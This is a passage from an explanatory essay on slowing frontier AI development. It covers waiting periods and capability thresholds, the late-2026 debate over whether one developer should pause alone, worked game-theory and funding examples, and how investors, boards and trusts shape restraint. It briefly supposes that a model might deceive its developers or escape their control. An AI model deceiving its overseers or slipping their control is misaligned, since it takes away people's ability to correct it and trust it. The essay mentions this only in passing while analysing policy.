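5. The law would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He also thinks a company that obeyed it should still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. These conditions weaken the charge that Anthropic wants regulation for its own protection, since a company with that aim would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits.

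For the speed limit, Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training a frontier model and using it for research on more capable ones. A fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. To take an unrealistic extreme, if each generation took a quarter less time than the last (eight months, then six, then 4.5, and so on), any number of generations would fit into 32 months. A mandatory 90-day wait between generations would limit developers to about four a year.

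The effect would be smaller if developers kept working with their older models during the wait, because they could prepare the next training run and start it as soon as the wait ended. The rule would also need to cover companies behind the frontier. Anthropic's own wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. Under a law with the same condition, a trailing company could use each new model immediately until it caught up, so the leader might lose up to three months of its lead with every generation.

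In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must also keep control of their future. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability.

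Thresholds would change the incentives differently from a waiting period. A leader that reached a threshold without good safeguards would have to stop while its rivals caught up. Reaching it first would be worth less, and the first company to solve the safety problem could move on first. Developers would then compete partly on safety, as Amodei hopes they will in a race to the top, but the reward would be much larger than a few extra recruits.

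The plan depends on measuring a model's capabilities reliably and on who decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can deceive its developers or break into a computer. The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the essay as a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". He would be right if each developer could choose its own thresholds and judge its own safeguards, but a regulator that did both could set stricter limits than any in Amodei's plan.

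## The argument over stopping alone

No law or treaty yet slows frontier AI development, so a developer that considers the race too dangerous has to decide what to do in the meantime. In November 2026, people who largely agree about the danger argued over whether such a developer should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, began the dispute on October 31 with *Against SURA* (2026). SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

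Under SURA, as Alexander describes it, companies that take the danger seriously should stop even if their rivals don't. Their employees, including those who work on safety, should resign even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI even if other countries keep developing it. Alexander objects that this leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

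### Saving a lead and spending it

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment (making AI act on human values and intentions) or on ways to make people more intelligent. He wants the pause to be mutual. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, even though the supporter has explained that China would pause too.

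Plan C is his fallback if governments cannot agree. The companies that care most about alignment would stay ahead during the race. Just before AI became superintelligent, they would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest less careful company allowed. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and then, just before that company overtook them, release a superintelligence they hoped was safe. A single careful company with a six-month lead would have six months for this work, while two companies with a joint lead of two months would have two months.

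The companies would wait until the end because they could then study models far more capable than today's and get help from them. Bostrom recommends the same timing. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause.

On this view, a careful company that stops now uses up its lead on research with weaker models, and a less careful company may be ahead at the decisive moment. A safety researcher who resigns weakens the team that would have to do the work. Alexander thinks these choices sacrifice Plan C for at best a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A. In June, Anthropic had repeated its warning that stopping alone could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

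The economics blogger Nicholas Decker supported Alexander two days later. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that careful companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training and by delaying when something looks wrong. Both take money or time, which only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders paused now, he says, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, so a pause today would waste the lead. The AI startup Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

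Plan C only works if the careful companies have a lead when they need one. Amodei wrote on November 30 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in Krym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The joint lead might be 6 to 12 months if every leading American company took part, but it would shrink to a few months at most if one refused. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is in effect following Plan C and will probably have a lead of less than a month.

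The companies would also have to recognise when to stop. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, criticises a related proposal, under which a developer halts only when auditors are not convinced that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. Plan C has the same weakness, and nobody knows at what point AI development becomes too dangerous to continue.

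### Whether the work itself is wrong

Mowshowitz answered Alexander on November 2 in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He starts from the rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too, regardless of what rivals are doing. In a section heading, he calls such work "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, whatever good might come of it.

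Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, though, and allows that someone could have "a damn good reason" to continue. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company builds the technology first and 40 percent if a careless one does. Halving the risk to everyone's life seems like a very good reason. A strict deontologist would still refuse to take part, but Mowshowitz would have to ask whether the numbers were right, so his disagreement with Alexander is partly about facts.

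He accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the possible good outcomes involve Plan C. But he doubts that calls to stop do Plan C much damage. It would be damaged if everyone at the careful companies resigned, but a few resignations and a louder public debate might help both plans by making the remaining companies more careful.

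In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026), the programmer Yair Halberstadt takes the other side on resignations. He argues that an engineer who refuses a safety job at a frontier developer doesn't slow it down, because an equally talented person who doesn't care about the danger will take the job. He advises people to accept such jobs, announce in advance what would make them leave, and resign together with colleagues if it happens. Resigning this way can also raise awareness, and may well attract more attention than never having applied. But his argument about replacement also applies to people who make models more capable. If someone just as good is always ready to replace them, their leaving wouldn't slow development either, though it would also sacrifice very little safety.

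### Irving's limited pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose an easy target. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a version of stopping alone that does include a plan for what happens if the race continues:

1. A frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or small-scale experiments as well.
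2. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and offers to adapt the definition later so that other companies and countries can use it.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

A company can start such a pause much sooner than a joint one, because it doesn't have to agree with anyone on what counts as capability research. It also keeps its staff and can continue improving its products, so it loses less revenue than a company that shuts down its laboratory.

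Decker argues that a pause until alignment is solved would never end, because people would have to rely on AI models to check other AI models and so could never be certain that it was solved. Irving's pause avoids this objection because it ends when rivals fail to follow, whether or not alignment is solved. Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, thinks people worry too much about a permanent stop. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares them to a man on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

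Alexander could still reply that even a limited pause uses up part of the lead too early. Alignment researchers may learn less from three months of work on the models of 2026 than from three months on their far more capable successors. Irving's plan is better only if the early pause has some chance of getting others to pause, or if the companies are likely to miss the right moment later.

### Buterin and the view from the other side

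Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026), he argues that Plan C is functionally the same as openly nationalistic calls for America to win the AI race. In both cases, people who think of themselves as the good guys rush to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. Plan C differs in that the winners intend to pause near the end, but until then outsiders see only a company going as fast as it can.

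Buterin uses one of Alexander's own ideas against him. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that Plan C fails this test. A Chinese laboratory that distrusted the American companies could adopt the same plan with itself as the careful developer, and both sides would then race.

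He also argues that the plan breeds mistrust between laboratories. It requires companies that have spent years trying to beat one another to believe each other's promises just when they would gain most by cheating. In his reply, Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but denied that the better side should then surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs.

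In a response published on LessWrong on December 3, Ben Pace says he thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels plan to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens builds a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a worse company is building one, and an employee must decide whether to stay.

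Pace is right that Alexander's examples leave out the danger of winning. Nobody expects a Ukrainian victory to kill everyone, but a careful developer that wins the AI race could still lose control of what it has built. The Mexican government, however, can stop both groups, and no AI company has that power over its rivals, so the comparison with Mexico is a good guide for governments rather than companies. The employee's choice is closer to the one that SURA is about. The right choice depends on whether leaving makes the worse company's device less likely to be built or only makes it the first to be finished.

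### A six-month lead, spent early

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both normally improve at the same rate. The leader stops all capability research for three months while the rival continues. When the leader starts again, it is three months ahead. It has had the best model throughout, so it has probably kept most of its customers, but it has used half the time it could have spent on alignment at the end.

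If the leader stops for nine months, the rival catches up after six. When the leader resumes, it is three months behind and has no lead left to use under Plan C. It may also find it harder to raise money and keep its researchers.

To see when either pause is worth the risk, take some figures from Roger Dearnaley, who commented on Krym's post. He supposes that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic leads and perhaps 60 percent if another company does. Assume also that the chance is 70 percent if the careful leader keeps only half its lead, and 90 percent if everyone slows down together. If q is the probability that the pause persuades the others to join, the three-month pause is worthwhile when

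90q + 70(1 − q) > 80,

which means that q must be more than 50 percent. For the nine-month pause, 60 replaces 70.

| | Three-month pause | Nine-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Position afterwards if nobody follows | 3 months ahead | 3 months behind |
| Chance that things go well if nobody follows | 70% | 60% |
| Chance of persuading the others that makes the pause worthwhile | More than 50% | More than 67% |

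These requirements are hard to meet, which is why someone who trusts the leading company would side with Alexander. But they apply only if the leader would otherwise keep its six-month lead until the end. If CA23 is right that the lead will be less than a month by then, racing might give only a 65 percent chance of success. Even the nine-month pause would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 17 percent chance of persuading the others. A small lead is therefore bad for Plan C, but it also means the leader loses less by stopping alone.

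### What the rival learns

A company's promise to be careful tells its rivals little, because a careless company can make the same promise. A pause tells them more if it costs something that a careless company would not give up. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the leader sincerely wants everyone to slow down. A sincere leader would certainly pause for three months, but an insincere one might also do so half the time, to improve its reputation or because its next training run wasn't ready. After seeing the pause, the rival should put the chance that the leader is sincere at

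0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40 percent.

In the assurance game described earlier, the rival holds back only if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to do the same. If it expects only a sincere leader to keep holding back, a 40 percent estimate that the leader is sincere is too low. The longer pause becomes convincing only after the leader has given up its whole lead, which happens by the seventh month. If only 5 percent of insincere leaders would let a rival overtake them, the rival's estimate then rises to 87 percent. But the rival is now in first place and has more to lose by stopping.

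Outside evaluators could make the shorter pause more convincing by confirming that the leader had really stopped its research. An insincere leader would then have to give up much more to pause. If only 20 percent of insincere leaders would still do it, the rival's estimate after three months would be 63 percent, which is enough, and the leader would still be ahead.

Amodei recently announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. A commenter on Krym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Research also continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the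 AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this figure is slightly too low. On that estimate, such a pause uses up very little of a company's lead, so it gives rivals little evidence that the company would accept a large loss.

Even a convincing pause won't persuade a rival to stop if it is determined to win no matter what, or if it would like to stop but has another competitor close behind it. An American company that trusted the leader completely might continue because it feared a Chinese competitor.

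### Who might follow

The dispute is therefore about whether a sacrifice by one developer would change what its rivals and governments do, or only who leads. Alexander expects it would mostly just change who leads. Irving thinks it is likely enough to influence rivals and governments to justify trying for a limited time.

Governments might respond even if rivals didn't. A company that gave up months of progress would have a good answer to Sacks's dare, and legislators might take its warnings more seriously. Lifland wants a pause to work the same way between countries. He and his colleagues would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing to China.

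They are more willing than Alexander to use up a lead early because they think it will take many years to make the risk very small. If so, a lead of 6 to 12 months is far too short to do that, and is more useful as a way to start negotiations. If a few months of research on very advanced models would be enough, the same lead is too valuable to risk on a signal.

There is little direct evidence about whether other developers would follow one that stopped alone. OpenAI paused frontier training after the Hugging Face incident (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), and less than a month later the heads of its main American rivals endorsed pacing. But the incident had alarmed the whole industry, so the pause may have had nothing to do with their decision.

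### Why conditional promises are hard to keep

Irving disputes the idea that a company's promise to pause if others do must be easier to get than a unilateral pause. Such a promise appears to avoid the problem of stopping alone, because the company risks nothing until its rivals move. But to keep it, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and Irving observes that companies don't tend to act on such evidence.

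Suppose company A has promised to pause as soon as company B does. B then postpones a large training run and moves a third of its researchers to safety work, but continues its smaller experiments. A's safety team says B has paused, while A's product team says B has only changed its schedule. Both readings are reasonable, but acting on the first would cost A a lot of money, so A waits for clearer evidence. B sees that A has not paused, concludes that the promise meant nothing, and starts the postponed training run.

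A promise to pause when models become dangerous has a similar problem. Westover expects arguments about whether a model is safe to be confusing and controversial, while the pressure to continue will be strong. Plan C also depends on such a judgement, because the companies must agree that superintelligence is close enough for them to stop. A company can pause alone without that agreement, since it only has to give an order to its own staff.

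Irving's plan only partly avoids this difficulty. The company resumes training if others don't follow, so it must eventually decide whether B's partial slowdown counts as following. Commercial pressure will again favour the reading that lets it train. But a mistake here would end a pause too early, while a mistake about a conditional promise can prevent a pause from starting. The company could reduce the ambiguity by setting a date in advance. For example, it could announce that it will resume after three months unless evaluators inside named rivals confirm that those rivals have stopped specified kinds of training.

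## Whether private investors reward speed

Some of the commercial pressure on frontier developers comes from their investors. OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money from private investors, so their freedom to hold back depends partly on whether those investors pay more for companies that move fast.

### How venture funding works

A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, universities and rich families and buys shares in young companies. Most of these companies fail or do modestly well, so a few have to repay the whole fund. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of 20 companies, $1 billion in all, and wants to return $3 billion. If 12 companies fail and seven return $100 million each, the last one must return $2.3 billion, 46 times what the fund paid for its shares.

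A fund in this position favours risky plans. Suppose a company's cautious plan would certainly triple the fund's money, while its fast plan has a 10 percent chance of multiplying it by 46 and otherwise loses everything. The fast plan returns 4.6 times the money on average, so the fund prefers it, even though the company would probably fail. The founder, who has only one company, may prefer the cautious plan.

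This reasoning applies mainly to early investments. Someone who bought OpenAI shares in spring 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, can't hope to make 46 times their money, because that would require OpenAI to be worth about $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. Later investors have other reasons to want growth.

Startups raise money in rounds. In each round, the company and its new investors agree on a price that depends heavily on how much the company has grown since the last round. A higher price lets the company raise the same amount by selling a smaller stake. If the price falls, earlier investors lose money on paper, and customers and job candidates may take the drop as a sign of trouble.

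Computing contracts add to the pressure. A developer reserves chips and data centres years ahead and must pay much of the price even if it earns little. It usually counts on revenue from future models to cover these costs.

Employees also depend on the next funding round, because part of their pay is in shares that they can rarely sell before the company is listed. Anthropic let its staff sell some shares at the price of its February 2026 round, roughly double that of the previous round, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic raises USD30b at USD380b valuation as Claude Code revenue surges*. A researcher who expects such a sale has a personal reason to want fast growth. If the share price falls instead, a rival can hire her more easily.

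### What a six-month delay could cost

Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash, spends $1.5 billion a month and earns $0.5 billion a month. These numbers are illustrative. Its net spending is $1 billion a month, so its runway, the time until the cash runs out, is 12 months. If it releases its new model on time, its monthly revenue will rise steadily to $1 billion over the next six months. If it delays the model by six months, its monthly revenue will stay at $0.5 billion.

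The table shows the developer's position after those six months. In the last column, the developer also stops training during the delay, which cuts its spending by a third. The valuations assume that investors pay 25 times annual revenue.

| After six months | Release on time | Delay, costs fixed | Delay, costs cut by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash left | $7.5 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion |
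| Monthly revenue | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Monthly net spending | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Runway | 15 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Valuation | $300 billion | $150 billion | $150 billion |

To raise another $12 billion, the developer would have to sell 4 percent of itself if it had released on time and 8 percent if it had delayed. Investors might also pay a lower multiple of revenue for a company that had stopped growing. At 15 times revenue, the valuation would be $90 billion, the developer would have to sell 13 percent, and its employees' shares would be worth 40 percent less than before the delay.

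The delay lowers the price in both cases, but it shortens the runway only if the developer cannot cut its costs. A developer that can stop paying for training ends up with a longer runway than if it had released on time. Even with fixed costs, the six-month figure is too pessimistic. If the delayed model eventually sells as well as it would have on time, revenue will reach $1 billion a month by the end of the year, and the developer will still have $1.5 billion in the bank. That is barely enough to survive without new investors, and it won't be enough if a rival has taken the developer's customers during the delay.

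### What investors paid for

Private investors put more money into AI developers in 2025 and early 2026 than into any earlier startups. The figures below come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), ARY News' *Anthropic clinches $380 billion valuation after $30 billion funding round*, Anthropic (2026) and the private-company research firm Sacra.

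| Developer | Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | $230 billion |

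Anthropic's valuation rose with its sales. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $14 billion in February, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), and had passed $47 billion by the May round. Investors therefore paid about 27 times run-rate revenue in February and about 21 times in May. Those sales came from models Anthropic had already released. If investors value a company this way, delaying a release will probably lower its valuation at the next round more than delaying the training of a later model, because the training delay wouldn't affect sales for months.

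xAI's price had much less to do with sales. Sacra estimates that it ended 2025 with revenue of about $500 million a year, not counting advertising on the social network X, which it also owned. Even allowing for X, investors must have been paying mainly for models that xAI had yet to build. A slowdown in training would threaten a price like that more directly.

OpenAI's latest fundraising is the closest thing to a test of how private investors respond to restraint, because it came after the company had delayed training runs. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but weak interest made it lower its targets, according to EconoTimes. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Investors may have been worried about a slowdown, but they may equally have disliked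 the high price or the postponed listing. The reduced target of $1.25 trillion is still 47 percent more than OpenAI was worth in the spring, so the delay did not stop the price from rising.

### Conditions attached to the money

Some investors made their funding for OpenAI conditional on the company restructuring. Investors in the October 2024 round could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not turn its profit-making arm into a more conventional business within two years. SoftBank, which led the March 2025 round, could cut the total from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025 and removed its caps on investors' profits, which had existed to limit the influence of profit. Investors had used their money to get the caps removed, but their conditions did not require OpenAI to release any model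 sooner.

Conditions in the 2026 round came closer to rewarding speed. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon's remaining $35 billion could be released if OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable human work. A developer that slowed its research would wait longer for money tied to that milestone. OpenAI has nevertheless postponed its listing, the other way to unlock the money, so the prospect of getting it sooner did not outweigh its reasons for waiting. SoftBank's $30 billion was to arrive in three parts over the year, as Sophia, Sriram and Hu reported for Reuters.

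Anthropic has a similar arrangement with the chipmaker AMD, which agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD delivered chips and Anthropic began using them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that AMD paid half of this early, when Anthropic went public. The arrangement rewards Anthropic for installing chips quickly, though it could use them for safety research or existing products as well as for training.

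Many of the largest investors in AI developers also supply them. Amazon, Google and Nvidia sell chips or computing power to the developers they invest in, so they gain from heavy spending on computing even if their stakes in those developers do badly. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), which announced the first $110 billion of its funding round, also promised that the company would use Nvidia systems drawing five gigawatts of power. It said leadership would go to whoever "can scale infrastructure fast enough to meet demand".

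### The computing bill

In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Anthropic's were smaller but grew quickly. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counts at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion when leased chips are included. Zinner puts the total at roughly $900 billion by the time Anthropic published its final prospectus in November.

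Anthropic owes much of this regardless of how much computing it uses, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

A six-month delay wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, although several years of slow growth might. Its computing bills are spread over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year. It also already had $131 billion in cash and expected to keep about $117 billion from the shares it sold in November. Together, these sums could pay that year's computing bill about three times over.

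Fixed contracts also don't oblige a developer to train new models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If it slowed its research, it could use many of the same chips to sell more access to its existing models, if customers wanted it. Irving proposes something similar, moving staff from capability research to products.

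### Whether the pressure changes decisions

There is little research on whether venture funding makes companies less careful. The economists Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri studied startups in Silicon Valley and reported in 2000 that those with venture capital brought their first products to market sooner. But venture capitalists may choose companies that are already fast, and the study did not cover AI or measure safety. A similar study of frontier developers would be hard because there are few of them and none is funded in a way that makes it a good comparison.

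In February 2025, Anthropic was days away from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about to close a funding round at a valuation of more than $60 billion when its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. According to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, staff offered to work through the night and finish the tests within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer and do the job properly. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

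Amodei called the delay "painful", but the funding round closed, and Anthropic was worth three times as much by September. So a few days' delay for safety tests didn't deter investors. Nobody knows how they would have reacted to a six-month delay. Amodei told the magazine that "you can't really fight the market head-on".

### Investors who might prefer restraint

Some investors have backed a company that promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They said their work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025, the company had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, though it had no product.

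Safe Superintelligence's fundraising shows that a developer can raise billions without promising quick sales. But Anthropic raised more than 20 times as much in May 2026 alone, and it is unclear whether investors would be as patient with a company that needed that much. Safe Superintelligence also never promised to go slowly. Its founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so they offered investors restraint in releasing models but not in training them.

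Investors also lose money when a developer causes an accident, but they can lose only their stake. Suppose an investor has a $1 billion stake in a developer whose next model has a 1 percent chance of destroying the company and doing $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The investor's expected loss is $10 million, while everyone else's is $10 billion. If a delay would remove the danger but reduce the value of the stake by $50 million, the investor is better off without the delay.

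Smaller accidents seem to cost investors little. In early 2026, xAI was in debt, and its chatbot's spread of sexualised images had drawn growing attention from regulators (Bloomberg, *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI*, 2026). SpaceX still bought it for $250 billion, $20 billion more than xAI's January valuation. But Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid.

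Many investors have a stronger reason to favour restraint, because they own shares in several rivals. Amazon, Nvidia and D. E. Shaw Ventures have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The fund manager Fidelity and the Emirati investment company MGX have backed both Anthropic and xAI. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an investor who owned equal shares of developers A and B would get 3 + 3 = 6 if both held back, 4 + 1 = 5 if only one raced, and 2 + 2 = 4 if both did. The investor would therefore want both to hold back, even though each developer does better by racing.

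No investor is known to have pressed rival developers to slow down together, and antitrust law would make it risky to try. Investors such as Amazon and Nvidia would also sell less computing power if developers slowed down. Fund managers have no such sales to lose, so they have a clearer interest in joint restraint, but they usually own too little of each company to insist on it.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

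Developers have tried to protect themselves from their investors by changing who controls the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled this arm and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. In principle, the board could stop a release or dismiss the chief executive however much money that cost.

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid". Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake,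 because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four members who had dismissed him left the board.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the decision last because OpenAI's employees could leave for a company with plenty of money and chips. A board that ordered a long and expensive pause might face the same threat.

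The crisis did not directly test restraint, though. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development were not why the board had acted. Helen Toner, one of the members who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board explained very little to the staff at the time, and employees might respond differently to a board that showed them evidence that a model was dangerous.

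After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release. But the Foundation also owns shares in the company, which OpenAI valued at more than $180 billion in February 2026. If the committee stopped an important release, the Foundation could lose billions of dollars it had planned to give away.

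### Public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's profit-making arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Such a company sells shares like any other, but its directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

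Benefit corporation status gives directors a defence if shareholders sue them for delaying a profitable model, but it does little to make them delay one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, and directors have wide discretion over how to balance that benefit against profit. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 after starting as a benefit corporation in Nevada.

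Investors have not avoided companies with legal duties like Anthropic's. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged Amodei to set up Anthropic as an ordinary startup. Amodei refused, and Schmidt invested anyway. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of these duties, but private investors had valued the company at almost $1 trillion in May.

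Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of its seven directors. The trustees own no shares in the company (Anthropic, 2026), so they lose no money if a delay lowers the share price. They also choose their own successors. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares don't carry ordinary voting rights. They can't vote out a board that slows the company down, though they could refuse to invest more.

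Anthropic’s seven founders have their own protection from investors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single share that gives them 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. The share carries no right to profits and lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders can use this power to resist investors who want more speed or to support speed themselves.

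The trust's majority on the board doesn't guarantee that it would win such a dispute. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look more like a good general oversight body than one built for AI safety. If the directors ordered a pause that both the founders and the staff opposed, their position would be much like that of OpenAI's board in 2023. The trust is more likely to succeed if the founders want to slow down and investors object, or if the founders disagree among themselves and enough employees side with the trust.

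## Whether stock prices and quarterly earnings punish restraint

A private company agrees on a share price with its investors no more than once every few months, while a listed company's share price can change every second the market is open. In the United States, a listed company must also publish its earnings every quarter. Critics have long argued that such frequent pricing and reporting lead to short-termism, in which managers give up long-run value to raise near-term earnings or the share price. A developer that delays a model loses sales now in return for benefits that come later, if at all, so short-termism would seem to make restraint harder.

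### Why managers inflate earnings that investors see through

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that wanting a high share price doesn't necessarily stop managers from cutting useful research to improve this year's earnings. Many economists used to argue that it would, because investors would notice the cuts and the shares would fall. In Stein's model, investors see a company's reported earnings but not its underlying earnings, and managers can secretly raise this year's figure at the expense of next year's.

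Suppose a company with underlying earnings of $100 million a year can add $5 million to this year's figure by cutting customer service, but the cut will reduce next year's earnings by $6 million. If it does this every year, it reports $99 million a year. Investors know about the habit, add back the missing $1 million, and value the company correctly.

Now suppose the managers stop cutting. They still bear the $6 million cost of last year's cuts, so they report $94 million. Investors can't see that anything has changed, so they add $1 million as usual and conclude that underlying earnings were only $95 million. If the latest year counts for one fifth of their forecasts, they now expect $1 million less in every future year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that lowers the company's market value by $10 million. Stopping gains the company only about half a million dollars, because it gives up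 $5 million now to save $6 million a year later. The share price will recover when next year's earnings come in, but managers who need a high price this year will keep cutting.

Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers reported honestly and investors believed them, but managers would then gain by inflating the figures.

In general, managers in the model pay for a project only if its yearly return is higher than

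h = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × (1 + πα/r) − 1.

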